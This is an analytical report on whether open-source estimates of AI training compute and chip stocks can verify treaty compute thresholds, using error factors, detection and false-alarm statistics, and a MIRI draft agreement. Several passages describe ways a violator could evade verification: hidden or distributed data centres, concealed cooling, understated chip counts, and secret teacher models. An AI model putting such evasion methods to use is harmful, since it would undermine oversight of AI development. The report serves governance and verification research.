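# Whether open-source estimates of AI compute are accurate enough for treaty thresholds

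## Compute thresholds, public estimates and what a verifier must decide

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that a developer uses to train an AI model. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format that computers use for decimals. The most powerful models of 2024 took roughly 10^25 FLOP to train, according to *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024). The chip stock is the set of AI chips that a company, a country or the world holds. Chips differ greatly in speed, so analysts convert them into H100-equivalents, which express each chip's computing power as a multiple of that of one Nvidia H100, a data-centre chip introduced in 2022.

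Several proposals for international agreements on AI would set compute thresholds. A compute threshold is an amount of training compute, or a number of chips, above which a rule applies, and some agreements could set both. A threshold is of little use if nobody can tell when a party has crossed it. Researchers outside the AI companies already estimate training compute and chip stocks from public information. The error of a factor of two to three that people who rely on these estimates often quote is optimistic as a general rule. Epoch AI, a research institute that publishes databases of AI models, chips and data centres, gives a factor of three as the narrowest error range for its estimates of models.

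### Why limit compute

Simple arithmetic ties chips to training compute. Multiply the number of chips by the peak speed of each, by the fraction of that peak which the chips actually reach, and by the length of the run in seconds. Take 10,000 H100s with a peak of about 10^15 FLOP per second each, running at 40% of peak for 100 days, which is 8.64 million seconds:

10^4 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 8.64 × 10^6 ≈ 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP

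The same fleet would reach 10^25 FLOP in about 29 days, so a cap on chips also loosely limits how fast anyone can accumulate training compute. An inspector with a chip count, a calendar and the developer's logs could do this calculation fairly accurately. An outsider usually has to guess at least one of the factors, and an error in any of them causes a proportional error in the result.

Having something to count matters more for AI than it did for some older weapons. Sarin has no civilian use, as Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari point out in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, but the same cluster of chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon. A compute threshold gives inspectors a number to check, so they do not have to judge whether a capability is dangerous. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies agree on limits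 based partly on a different number, perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Business Standard's *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development* notes that he did not specify an initial limit. Measuring perplexity requires access to the model, so it cannot be done from satellite images.

Compute also depends on hardware that few firms can make. One Dutch company, ASML, supplies all the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the most advanced chips, and it buys its mirrors from a single German firm, Zeiss. In Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, members of a research group that wants a long halt to frontier training build their case on this bottleneck. They concede that someone training a small model on one computer may be impossible to detect, but argue that the same isn't true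 of going well beyond today's largest models, which would take hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years.

Compute measures danger only indirectly. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, call the size of a training run "sometimes a proxy for risk", and they use it partly because better targets are still hard to specify. They also list algorithmic progress among the core difficulties of verification. As algorithms improve, the same capability takes less compute, so a fixed limit permits more capable systems each year. Lowering the limit to keep pace makes cheating harder to detect, because a violator needs a smaller fleet of chips.

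### Where diplomacy stands

As of early December 2026, no international agreement with a compute limit appears to be in force or under public negotiation. Press coverage concentrates on talks between the United States and China and on the G20, so a proposal made elsewhere could have gone unreported. The European Union's AI Act sets a training compute threshold above which developers have extra duties, but it does not forbid larger runs.

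Washington and Beijing agreed in September 2026 to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to open a channel for reporting incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which are nearly identical except that the White House uses "Super Intelligence" where the Chinese text has "AI". According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the dialogue to cover how to test advanced models before release and keep human judgement in command. Neither topic involves a limit on compute.

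Donald Trump and Xi Jinping then met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should be involved in any military decision that uses AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The agreement does not appear in any written statement from the talks (VOA, *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*), and neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance (TechRadar, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). In the Chinese account, Xi called for coordination against AI safety risks and for AI to remain under human control (Global Times, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026). Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department had tightened its rules on remote access to advanced chips. Those rules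 restrict a rival's compute, but the United States imposed them alone and China objected.

A mutual limit would require both governments to change policy. VOA reports that Trump has said he opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, and according to Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*, both governments have so far refused to slow AI through regulation.

The other live initiative is British Prime Minister Andy Burnham's proposal that the G20 adopt a "Manchester Compact" at its summit on 27–28 November 2027. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* lists four safeguards: human control, transparency from developers, independent assessment and public benefit. Independent assessment could one day include checks on compute, but nothing published so far proposes them. Few people know what form the compact will take, according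 to a Politico analysis relayed in enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*. Explicit compute limits exist only in proposals, including a draft agreement written by researchers, not governments, that would cap training at 10^24 FLOP.

### The three questions

If governments signed such an agreement, a verifier would have to decide, case by case, whether a party had broken it. The verifier could be a rival state or an international agency. Wasil and colleagues sort the possible violations into unauthorised training and unauthorised data centres. Separating the chips from the buildings that house them makes estimates easier to judge, so the verifier has three questions to answer, about training, chips and buildings.

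To decide whether a known training run exceeded the limit, the verifier compares an estimate of the model's training compute with the legal figure. How reliable this comparison is depends on the estimate's error factor, k. The 90% interval runs from the estimate divided by k to the estimate times k. With a limit of 10^25 FLOP, an estimate of 8 × 10^24 and a k of three, the interval runs from about 2.7 × 10^24 to 2.4 × 10^25. The developer may therefore have stayed far below the limit or used more than twice what it allows.

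To check whether a party holds more chips than it declared, a verifier subtracts the declared total from an outside estimate, and a modest error in that estimate can be large relative to the difference. If a country declares a million H100-equivalents and the estimate could be off by 20%, then 200,000 undeclared chips would be within the margin of error. On the assumptions used above, that many chips would reach 10^25 FLOP in about a day and a half.

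An undeclared facility is a site with AI chips that its owner has not reported as the agreement requires. A verifier has to find the site before estimating how many chips it holds, so the error margin of that estimate matters only after the search has succeeded. Verifiers can use satellites to look for cooling equipment and waste heat, and check grid data for an unexplained load. Wasil and colleagues also list countermeasures: building underground, releasing the heat into a large body of water, and putting the data centre inside a power plant.

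Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres. Few companies make the chips, so a verifier can monitor the supply chain, and any chips that left a factory but are not in a declared data centre must be somewhere undeclared. They also worry about distributed training, in which several sites work on one model. They give 5,000 chips as an example of a small-to-medium site. If those were H100s running at 40% of peak, one site would need about 58 days to reach 10^25 FLOP, and ten sites would need about six, before any losses from linking them. A search for giant campuses would miss all ten. Still, they want both chips and data centres monitored, and a discrepancy in the chip count may be the best reason to start looking for a secret site.

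### Open sources and other sources

An open-source estimate uses only public or commercially available information, without the cooperation of the developer or the state concerned. The term is unrelated to open-source software. For a training run, the evidence might be a technical paper that gives the sizes of the model and its training data, or an executive's remark about the number of chips. Estimates of chip stocks rely on manufacturers' sales figures, customs records and press reports of large orders. Estimates for data centres use satellite images, building permits and filings about power connections.

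Epoch AI does this work across all three subjects. Academic groups and think tanks study narrower questions, such as how many chips smugglers move past export controls. Commercial analysts such as SemiAnalysis sell figures on chip shipments and data-centre construction, largely to clients who want to forecast a manufacturer's earnings. An accurate forecast of Nvidia's revenue may not show where its chips ended up. Arms control offers some encouragement. Wasil and colleagues cite the Open Nuclear Network, a non-governmental group that used commercial satellite images to reveal new tunnelling and drilling at China's Lop Nur nuclear test site.

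States can gather more information than open-source analysts can. In arms-control treaties, "national technical means" are the methods a state can use without the other side's permission. Wasil and colleagues include customs data, financial intelligence, whistleblowers and energy monitoring among these, alongside satellites. The public can get some of this information too, since anyone can buy a satellite image, but only governments have access to bank reports on suspicious payments and grid data obtained through espionage. Secret data can also be imprecise, since Wasil and colleagues warn that energy measurements may reveal only large violations.

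Outside analysts and spies both depend on what the other side leaves visible. Andersson Sundén and colleagues examined 33 arms-control treaties from 1959 to 2015 and found ten clauses against interfering with national technical means and seven against concealment, all in bilateral treaties. Unless a multilateral AI agreement included such clauses, a party could put a roof over its cooling equipment without violating it. The party could also stop publishing information about its clusters. Today's estimates draw on announcements that companies make to impress investors, so their accuracy may be a poor guide to how well the same methods would work on a government with something to hide.

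Declarations come from the monitored party itself, so they are only as reliable as the checks on them. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) proposes that AI companies regularly report how they use their compute and that third-party auditors verify the reports. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) argue that robust auditing could hold the error to about 6% even when companies try to cheat. That figure comes from an argument about a system nobody has built, so it deserves some caution. Still, it is a much smaller error than a factor of three, because auditors would have access to company records.

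Inspections go further because they put people on the site. For thirteen years, thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk and watched every truck that left. Scher and Thiergart suggest that inspectors at a data centre could count the chips and install cameras to check that none leave. Inspectors could also check a register of what the chips have been used for, until the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a forbidden training run.

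### Detection and false alarms

Whatever the source of an uncertain estimate, a verifier must decide when to act on it. For example, a police officer judging speeds by eye on a street with a 50 km/h limit might stop every car that seems to be going faster than 54. If she stops 80 of every 100 cars actually travelling at 60, her detection probability, the chance that a real violation raises an alarm, is 80% at that speed. If she also stops 10 of every 100 cars travelling at a lawful 45, her false-alarm rate, the chance that a compliant party raises an alarm, is 10%.

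The officer treats a driver as suspect when she estimates his speed at more than 54 km/h. This is her alarm line, and it need not equal the legal limit. If she raises it to 60, she will stop only about two of the hundred lawful drivers, but she will also let half of the speeding cars go. Moving the line always reduces one kind of mistake and increases the other. To reduce both, she needs a better instrument, such as a radar gun.

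For political reasons, states have often declined to accuse others of arms control violations they suspected. Andersson Sundén and colleagues observe that states have tended not to demand challenge inspections when a great power backed the violator. They propose an automatic trigger, so that an anomaly in the compute data would set off an inspection without any state having to make an accusation. A false alarm would set off an inspection just as readily as a real violation, and no diplomat could stop it.

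## How an error margin becomes a detection probability and a false-alarm rate

Analysts estimate training compute by multiplying several uncertain numbers, so the error is expressed as a factor. Suppose an analyst knows the number of chips to within a factor of 1.5, the length of the run to within a factor of 1.5, and the utilisation (the fraction of peak speed that the chips reach) to within a factor of 1.3. The margin for utilisation is realistic. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a guide to how the institute fills gaps in its database of models, gives 30–50% as the typical range for large training runs, which is within a factor of about 1.3 of 39%. If all three figures were off by the full amount in the same direction, the estimate would be off by a factor of 2.9. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the combined error factor is about 1.9.

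That 1.9 comes from working in logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition. The natural logarithms of 1.5 and 1.3 are 0.41 and 0.26. To combine independent errors that add, one squares them, sums the squares and takes the root:

√(0.41² + 0.41² + 0.26²) ≈ 0.63, and e^0.63 ≈ 1.9

### From the error factor to the alarm line

Logarithms also let a verifier turn an error factor, k, into a detection probability. Assume that the logarithm of the estimate follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with its centre at the logarithm of the true value. In any normal distribution, 90% of values lie within 1.645 standard deviations of the centre. An error factor of k means that 90% of estimates lie within ln k of it. The standard deviation, σ, is therefore:

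σ = ln k / 1.645

For k = 3, that gives 0.67.

Epoch AI's error factors are for 90% intervals. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), written for the US Congress, used a very similar "factor of uncertainty" for estimates of the size of underground nuclear tests, but with 95% intervals. An error factor of 3 at the 90% level is about 3.7 at the 95% level, so a "factor of three" from a seismologist is a tighter claim than a "factor of three" from Epoch AI.

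If a developer's training run used exactly as much compute as the agreement allows, 90% of estimates will fall between the threshold divided by k and the threshold times k, with 5% below that range and 5% above it. Only the high estimates can cause a false alarm, so a verifier that accepts a 5% false-alarm rate for such a developer should set the alarm line at k times the threshold. With a limit of 10^25 FLOP and a k of 3, the verifier would ignore every estimate below 3 × 10^25 FLOP.

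A violator uses r times the threshold. Estimates of its compute centre on r, and the verifier notices only if one comes out above k. The gap between the two, in standard deviations, is (ln r − ln k)/σ. Substituting for σ gives the detection probability:

P = Φ(1.645 × (ln r / ln k − 1))

Here Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below a point z standard deviations above its centre. For a run at twice the limit and a k of 3, ln 2 / ln 3 is 0.63. Subtracting 1 leaves −0.37, multiplying by 1.645 gives −0.61, and Φ(−0.61) gives a 27% chance of detection. The verifier catches half of violations when r equals k, because the bracket is then zero, and 95% when r equals k².

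The table applies the formula to four error factors. The percentages are this report's own calculations, not published measurements. The first row uses the optimistic end of the often-quoted "factor of two to three", and the other three use the Confident, Likely and Speculative classes from Epoch AI's database.

| Error factor (k) | Detection at 2× the threshold | Detection at 5× | Detection at 10× | Size of violation for 50% detection | Size of violation for 95% detection |
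|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 99% | over 99% | 2× | 4× |
| 3 | 27% | 78% | 96% | 3× | 9× |
| 10 | 13% | 31% | 50% | 10× | 100× |
| 31 | 9% | 19% | 29% | 31× | about 960× |

In the bottom row, a developer that doubles the limit raises its chance of setting off an alarm from 5% to 9%, so the estimate is nearly useless for detecting a violation of that size. If the limit were 10^25 FLOP, a run 960 times that size would occupy a million H100s for about nine months at 40% utilisation, which would raise suspicion even without a careful estimate.

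The same formula works for a chip inventory if the declared total replaces the threshold. Inventory estimates can have much smaller errors. With a k of 1.2, the verifier would have a 95% chance of detecting a stock 1.44 times the declared total.

### Moving the line

A 5% false-alarm rate is only a convention. For a k of 3, the choices look like this:

| Alarm line, as a multiple of the threshold | False alarms for a party exactly at the threshold | Detection of a violation at 2× |
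|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 85% |
| 1.5 | 27% | 67% |
| 2 | 15% | 50% |
| 3 | 5% | 27% |
| 4.7 | 1% | 10% |

The same method can look excellent or hopeless depending on the alarm line, the estimate above which a country protests. In 1987 the US Defense Department told senators that a Soviet test estimated at the legal limit of 150 kilotons might have been 300, because the method had a factor-of-two uncertainty. The Office of Technology Assessment called this misleading, because a 300-kiloton test had less than one chance in 40 of producing an estimate of 150 or below. It also conceded that a cheat needed only an estimate within the error of a lawful test, which could be above 150. If the United States had protested only at estimates above 300 kilotons, half of all 300-kiloton tests would have passed. Both sides had the statistics roughly right but assumed different alarm lines.

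Compliant parties can make violations easier to detect by staying well below the threshold. If they all keep to 1/k of the threshold, the verifier can put the alarm line at the threshold itself and still raise false alarms against at most 5% of them. The chance of detecting a violation at twice the threshold then rises to 95% for a k of 2, 85% for 3, 69% for 10 and 63% for 31. A violation needs to reach only k times the threshold, instead of k² times, for the verifier to have a 95% chance of detecting it.

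This shifts the burden of the uncertainty from the verifier to the developers. Under a limit of 10^25 FLOP, a k of 3 would hold them to 3.3 × 10^24 and a k of 31 to about 3.2 × 10^23, and anyone who used the full legal allowance would face an even chance of a false alarm. States may not keep to these lower levels voluntarily. The Office of Technology Assessment thought a verifier must assume that a country will conduct nuclear tests right up to the limit. An agreement could instead build in the margin by setting the legal limit below the level that worries the parties.

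### How much detection is enough

Whether a 27% chance of detection deters a state from violating a treaty depends on the stakes. *Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) treats verification as a game between an inspector and a state. If the state gains d from an undetected violation and loses b from a detected one, then, leaving false alarms aside, it does better by complying when the detection probability is above d/(b + d). At 50% detection, the penalty only has to exceed the gain. At 27% it has to be about 2.7 times the gain, at 13% seven times, and at 9% nearly ten times. A government that expects a decisive advantage from advanced AI might not believe it would face a penalty that large.

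False alarms weaken deterrence too, because a state that may face punishment anyway has less reason to comply. They can also undermine inspection itself. If the state is certain to comply, verification produces only false alarms, which harm both sides, so an inspector free to decide each time would be tempted to skip the check. The state could then cheat safely. Avenhaus shows that the inspector can avoid this problem by always verifying and credibly announcing its false-alarm rate in advance. It should choose the lowest rate at which the state no longer gains from cheating.

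For compute, suppose the penalty for a violation is twice the gain from it and a false alarm does the state almost no harm. The verifier then has to catch one violation in three. For runs at twice the threshold and a k of 3, it would lower the alarm line from 3 times the threshold to about 2.7, and a party at the threshold would then set off a false alarm 7% of the time. With a k of 10, the same deterrence would mean a false-alarm rate of 18%. This is an argument for writing the alarm line into the agreement, as Andersson Sundén and colleagues' proposal for automatic inspections would in effect require.

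### Many honest parties, few violators

If the false-alarm rate is 5% per training run, the chance of at least one false alarm grows as the verifier checks more runs. Suppose twenty developers each train one model exactly at the limit, and the errors in the estimates are independent. The chance that none of them sets off an alarm is 0.95^20, or 36%, so there is a 64% chance that at least one honest developer comes under suspicion.

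Assuming twenty runs exactly at the limit is pessimistic. If all twenty used half the permitted compute and k were 3, the chance of any false alarm would fall to about 7%. But there could be far more than twenty runs. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) extrapolated from current trends and gave a median forecast of 165 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and 81 above 10^26. Subtracting one median from the other leaves roughly 84 models within a factor of ten below 10^26, all of them lawful if the limit were set there. If k were 10 and the models were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, they would produce about one false alarm in total. A real limit would probably lead developers to bunch just beneath it, which would produce more false alarms.

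The share of alarms that are correct depends on how common violations are. Suppose 5% of 1,000 runs are violations, and the verifier detects half of them and raises false alarms on 5% of the compliant runs. It would correctly flag 25 of the 50 violations and wrongly flag about 47 of the 950 compliant runs. Only about one alarm in three would be correct, even though the false-alarm rate is 5%. With the same detection and false-alarm rates, about one alarm in eleven would be correct if 1% of runs were violations, and about seven in ten if 20% were.

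The starting probability of a violation, which statisticians call the prior, depends on motive and opportunity and cannot come from the compute estimate. The Office of Technology Assessment compared the problem to deciding whether marks on a frozen river mean that somebody has walked across. The answer depends partly on how thick the ice is and whether there was anything worth having on the other side. Two governments that distrust each other will start from different priors, so they can honestly disagree about whether the same estimate shows a violation.

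An alarm that is right one time in three is still useful if the response is mild. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) sets out escalating responses to ambiguous evidence: ask for clarification, investigate a specific point, demand more intrusive checks in a narrow area, demand that a cluster pause, and impose partial penalties. Such an alarm easily justifies a request for clarification and perhaps a visit, but it would be a poor basis for sanctions because two of every three targets would be innocent.

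The absence of an alarm is even less informative. In the same example, 25 of the roughly 930 runs that raise no alarm are violations, so seeing no alarm lowers the probability of a violation only from 5% to 2.7%.

### Combining estimates

Combining several estimates can reduce the error. If n analysts produce estimates with equal, independent errors, averaging the logarithms of their estimates divides the standard deviation by √n and reduces the error factor from k to k^(1/√n). Four independent estimates with a k of 3 give a combined k of about 1.7, which raises the detection probability at twice the threshold from 27% to 67%. The Office of Technology Assessment made the same calculation for seismology and found that if each method has an error factor of 2, combining two independent methods reduces it to 1.6 and combining three reduces it to 1.5.

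Independent estimates of a model's compute are hard to get. Analysts can calculate compute from the hardware and the length of the training run, calculate it from the size of the model and its training data, or infer it from benchmark scores. For a secretive developer, the chip count and the model size may both come from the same leak. If the leak is wrong, both calculations are wrong, so their agreement adds little evidence.

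A correlation of 0.5 between the errors removes most of the gain from averaging. The standard deviation of the average is then σ × √((1 + (n − 1) × 0.5)/n). For four estimates, the combined k is about 2.4, and detection at twice the threshold reaches only 37%. Adding more estimates hardly helps, because even an unlimited number would leave a k of about 2.2. Clemen and Winkler (1985) make the general point in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* that a set of dependent sources is worth as much as some smaller number of independent ones. At this correlation, four estimates are worth 1.6 independent ones, and adding more can never raise that above two.

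Repeated violations give the verifier more chances to detect one. A developer that trains five models at twice the limit, each with a 27% chance of detection, has about an 80% chance of being detected at least once if the estimation errors are independent. They will not be independent if analysts underestimate every run for the same reason, such as assuming too low a utilisation for that developer. The Office of Technology Assessment stressed the distinction between random and systematic error. A cheat cannot predict which way a random error will fall, but it can exploit a systematic error that runs in its favour. Open-source estimates are particularly vulnerable to this because analysts publish them, so a developer that knows its true compute can compare the two figures before it plans the next run.

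On-site instruments can take many more readings than an outside analyst can. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) describes a monitor that measures the electric current supplied to a chip to detect training hidden among declared work. It raises an alarm only when three of five consecutive time windows look suspicious. If honest windows looked suspicious 5% of the time, independently of one another, at least three of any five would do so only about 0.1% of the time. In the experiment, the monitor caught all 188 episodes of hidden training. It raised no false alarms while the chip was generating text and at most four while it was idle, and the results held across a tenfold range of sensitivity settings. This was a small test on cooperative hardware, not a working inspection system, but no remote estimate of a training run comes close to matching its combination of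 high detection and few false alarms.

### Where the model breaks down

The formula's accuracy depends on k, which is often a judgement. Epoch AI assigns its classes by considering which inputs are uncertain and by how much. For example, a medical model called MedBERT trained for a week on one known chip, but its developers did not report the number format, which could change the compute estimate by a factor of four. This reasoning is sensible, but it does not prove that nine out of ten true values fall inside the stated intervals. Checking that would require the true compute of many models whose developers have kept it secret.

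Suppose the stated intervals contain the truth only 70% of the time, a common sort of overconfidence. A stated k of 3 then corresponds to a true k of 5.7. If a verifier kept its alarm line at 3 times the threshold, its false-alarm rate would be 15% instead of 5%. If it raised the line to restore the 5% rate, the probability of detecting compute at twice the threshold would fall from 27% to 16%.

The classes can also overstate the error in a compute figure. Each label reflects whichever of three recorded values is most uncertain, the model's compute, size or training data, so a model with well-documented compute can get a poor grade because its data figure is vague. Compute reported by a developer gets the same Confident label as an estimate based on a guess about utilisation, although a truthful report has far less error than a factor of three.

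The calculation is least reliable in the tails of the normal distribution. The Office of Technology Assessment regarded that distribution as a convenience that roughly fits reality near the centre but almost certainly doesn't fit the tails. The 50% figures in the first table are therefore more reliable than the 95% figures, and a stated false-alarm rate of 1% is less reliable than one of 15%.

The calculations so far assume that errors are unintentional. But a developer that expects scrutiny can understate its chip count, leak a false training date or split a run between sites so that part of it goes unnoticed. If it halves the analysts' estimate, a run at four times the limit will look like a run at twice the limit. With a k of 3, the detection probability falls from 67% to 27%, and readers will not be able to tell from the published interval that the estimate was manipulated.

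For a hidden site, the verifier must also multiply the result by the chance of finding the site. If a verifier has a 30% chance of finding a site, and then a 50% chance of showing that it is large enough to break the rules, the overall detection probability is 15%. Nobody has a reliable figure for the chance of finding a hidden site. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) judges that a facility of 100,000 H100-equivalents would be difficult to hide, but that verifiers could not rule out a hidden one with full confidence. Scher and Thiergart expect small sites to become harder to find as chips get more efficient, since the same computing power will draw less electricity.

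A violator can choose between these routes. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a verification regime is roughly as likely to detect a violation as its weakest part is, because a rational cheat will choose the route least likely to be detected. This assumes that route is practical, and a secret data centre may cost far more than an oversized run in a declared one. If the costs are similar, a regime that catches half of the oversized runs at known sites and 15% of those at hidden sites has a detection probability of about 15%.

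## A draft agreement with a limit of 10^24 FLOP

In November 2025 the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that argues for a halt to the development of superintelligent AI, published a full draft of an international agreement with compute limits. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would stop anyone from building AI far smarter than humans until somebody knows how to do it safely. Scher and colleagues describe their thresholds as guesses that need further study.

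The draft bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP. A developer planning a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP must first open its code and data to review and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Runs below 10^22 FLOP need no permission. Nobody may train an existing model further with more than 10^23 FLOP. The draft does not try to stop people using existing models, because the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of many of them are already public.

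The hardware threshold is low. Any set of AI chips with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, must be in a declared facility that inspectors can visit. Three standard servers with eight H100s each in one building would exceed the threshold. MIRI's *Summary* compares the limit to the cluster of a well-funded university lab.

The training limit is also far below the compute used to train frontier models. About 30 models had used more than 10^25 FLOP as of 2025, according to MIRI, and Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 above 10^24. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, so the agreement would prohibit a new training run of that size. If a verifier had only an outside estimate with an error factor of 3, and raised an alarm only when the estimate exceeded three times the limit, it would miss such a run half the time.

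Negotiators would also have to agree on how to count operations. The draft counts them either in the number format the developer used or as their 16-bit equivalent, whichever gives the higher total. H100s perform 8-bit operations twice as fast as 16-bit ones, so without this rule a developer could claim that an 8-bit run had used only half as much compute. The draft's definition of a training run also covers fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and large searches for good settings, which outsiders may never hear about.

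### What 16, 100 or 10,000 chips can do

The number of chips determines how quickly a cheat can reach the training limit. In an appendix to the draft, Scher and colleagues calculate how long clusters of different sizes would take and rate the methods that foreign verifiers could use to find them. The table gives the main results, with a dash where they did not rate a method.

| Cluster size (H100-equivalents) | 100,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 100 | 16 |
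|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to 10^22 FLOP | 100 seconds | 17 minutes | 3 hours | 1.2 days | 7 days |
| Time to 10^24 FLOP | 3 hours | 1.2 days | 12 days | 117 days | 2 years |
| Target date for registration | Day 1 | Day 1 | Day 10 | Day 100 | Year 2 |
| Satellites and aircraft | very useful | very useful | somewhat | – | – |
| Power monitoring | very useful | very useful | – | – | – |
| Mandatory reporting | very useful | very useful | very useful | very useful | very useful |
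| Supply-chain tracking | very useful | very useful | very useful | very useful | very useful |
| Inspections | very useful | very useful | very useful | very useful | somewhat |
| Whistleblowers | very useful | very useful | very useful | very useful | very useful |
| Black-market monitoring | – | very useful | very useful | very useful | very useful |
| Interviews and human intelligence | somewhat | somewhat | somewhat | somewhat | somewhat |

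The times assume 8-bit arithmetic at 50% of peak speed. With 16-bit arithmetic at 40% of peak, as in the earlier examples, each would be about 2.5 times as long.

Satellites and power data get the top rating only for clusters of 10,000 or more chips. *How to Catch a GPU* also puts the limit of reliable satellite detection at that size, or about 10 megawatts. At 1,000 chips, satellites help somewhat and power monitoring does not, yet such a cluster could reach the 10^24 FLOP limit in 12 days. Neither method helps at 100 chips, and a cluster of that size could reach the limit in less than four months.

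Most methods that still work at that size require legal powers or inside help. A government can order owners to report their clusters and manufacturers to hand over sales records, but an outside analyst can only ask. Journalists can investigate the black market, and a whistleblower might talk to them, but a verifier can hardly rely on that. Scher and colleagues list open-source intelligence among the tools for intelligence agencies and police, and do not claim that it would be enough.

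The ratings are judgements without detection probabilities. They are also hard to reconcile with the timetable in the draft's text, which gives countries 120 days to find and register every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents. The appendix allows two years for clusters between 16 and 100. Single H100s are never expected to be registered in the appendix, but one chip would need 32 years to reach the training limit.

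Large clusters are easier to find but leave little time to react. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents could finish a forbidden run in little more than a day, so a verifier has to find the site before the run starts. The draft gives a party five days to explain its activities if another party questions them. In that time, the same site could perform about 4 × 10^24 FLOP.

Small clusters could also add up. Seven sets of 16 chips have slightly more computing power than the 100-chip cluster in the table. The draft treats separate sets as one cluster if fast links connect them or if they work on the same job, and it bans research into methods that would make distributed training easier. But each set would be only two servers in a room, which would be hard to spot from the street.

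### How much error each rule can tolerate

If the error factor is k and the alarm line is set at k times the lawful level, a verifier has a 95% chance of catching a violation of k² times the lawful level. The largest tolerable error factor is therefore the square root of the ratio of the violation to the lawful level. This table applies that rule to the draft, with a false-alarm rate of 5% for a party exactly at the lawful level. The last two rows assume a country that declares a million H100-equivalents.

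| Task | Lawful level | Violation | Ratio | Largest tolerable k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check a declared run against the ban | 10^24 FLOP | 2 × 10^24 FLOP | 2 | 1.4 |
| Recognise a large undeclared run | 10^22 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP | 100 | 10 |
| Recognise forbidden further training of an old model | 10^22 FLOP | 10^23 FLOP | 10 | 3.2 |
| Recognise an undeclared cluster | 16 chips | 1,000 chips | 63 | 7.9 |
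| Notice 100,000 extra chips in a national total | 1 million | 1.1 million | 1.1 | 1.05 |
| Notice 10,000 extra chips in a national total | 1 million | 1.01 million | 1.01 | 1.005 |

Even Epoch AI's narrowest error factor, 3, is too wide for a declared run. Inspectors could make much more accurate estimates, because the developer has to show them the code and data and give its own FLOP estimate in advance. If Dean and Larsen are right that robust auditing could hold the error to about 6%, that would be more than accurate enough.

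Undeclared runs are much easier to judge, because every run above 10^22 FLOP needs approval. An analyst who learns of an unapproved run at 10^24 FLOP only has to show that it exceeded 10^22, not that it crossed the ban. An estimate with an error factor of 10, Epoch AI's middle class, is accurate enough for that because the two limits are a factor of 100 apart. The analyst still has to find out that the run took place.

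An accurate estimate can also miss training above the threshold if it covers the wrong model. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes a method, identified by Pistillo and Villalobos, for getting around training limits. The developer trains a large "teacher" model above the threshold, keeps it secret, and uses it to train a smaller model that stays below the threshold. Analysts who saw only the smaller model could estimate its compute accurately and find nothing wrong.

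A verifier who has found a cluster could distinguish 1,000 chips from 16 with even a rough outside estimate. National totals need far more precision. An outside estimate would have to be accurate to about 5% to reveal 100,000 missing chips and to about 0.5% to reveal 10,000, enough to reach the banned level in 1.2 days. Scher and colleagues estimate that between 100,000 and 1 million H100s have already been smuggled into China, so the uncertainty for some of the chips that matter most is a factor of ten. The draft relies on a register of chips rather than on national estimates. The register must list chips by location, type and, where possible, serial number, with an update every 90 days and two weeks' notice before any chips move.

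Outside estimates could still help decide where inspectors go, but the draft allows at most 20 challenge inspections (short-notice visits to suspected sites) in any one country each year. If analysts screened 1,000 innocent buildings with large power connections and wrongly flagged 5% of them, they would produce 50 false leads. Each inspection also needs a consensus of the Executive Council, whose first two members are the United States and China, so as written, either country could veto an inspection on its own territory.

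The draft strengthens remote monitoring in one respect, by barring parties from interfering with each other's satellites and other national technical means or deliberately concealing sites from them. Putting a roof over cooling equipment to hide it would therefore be a violation, and might be easier to detect than the training run.

### Drafts with other limits

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* accompanies Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It has the same limits of 10^22, 10^23 and 10^24 FLOP and the same limit of 16 H100-equivalents. According to a footnote, 16 is twice the number the book calls clearly safe. Lowering that limit to eight would make it easier to show that a 1,000-chip site was illegal, since the tolerable error factor would rise from 7.9 to 11. But verifiers would have to find many more small clusters.

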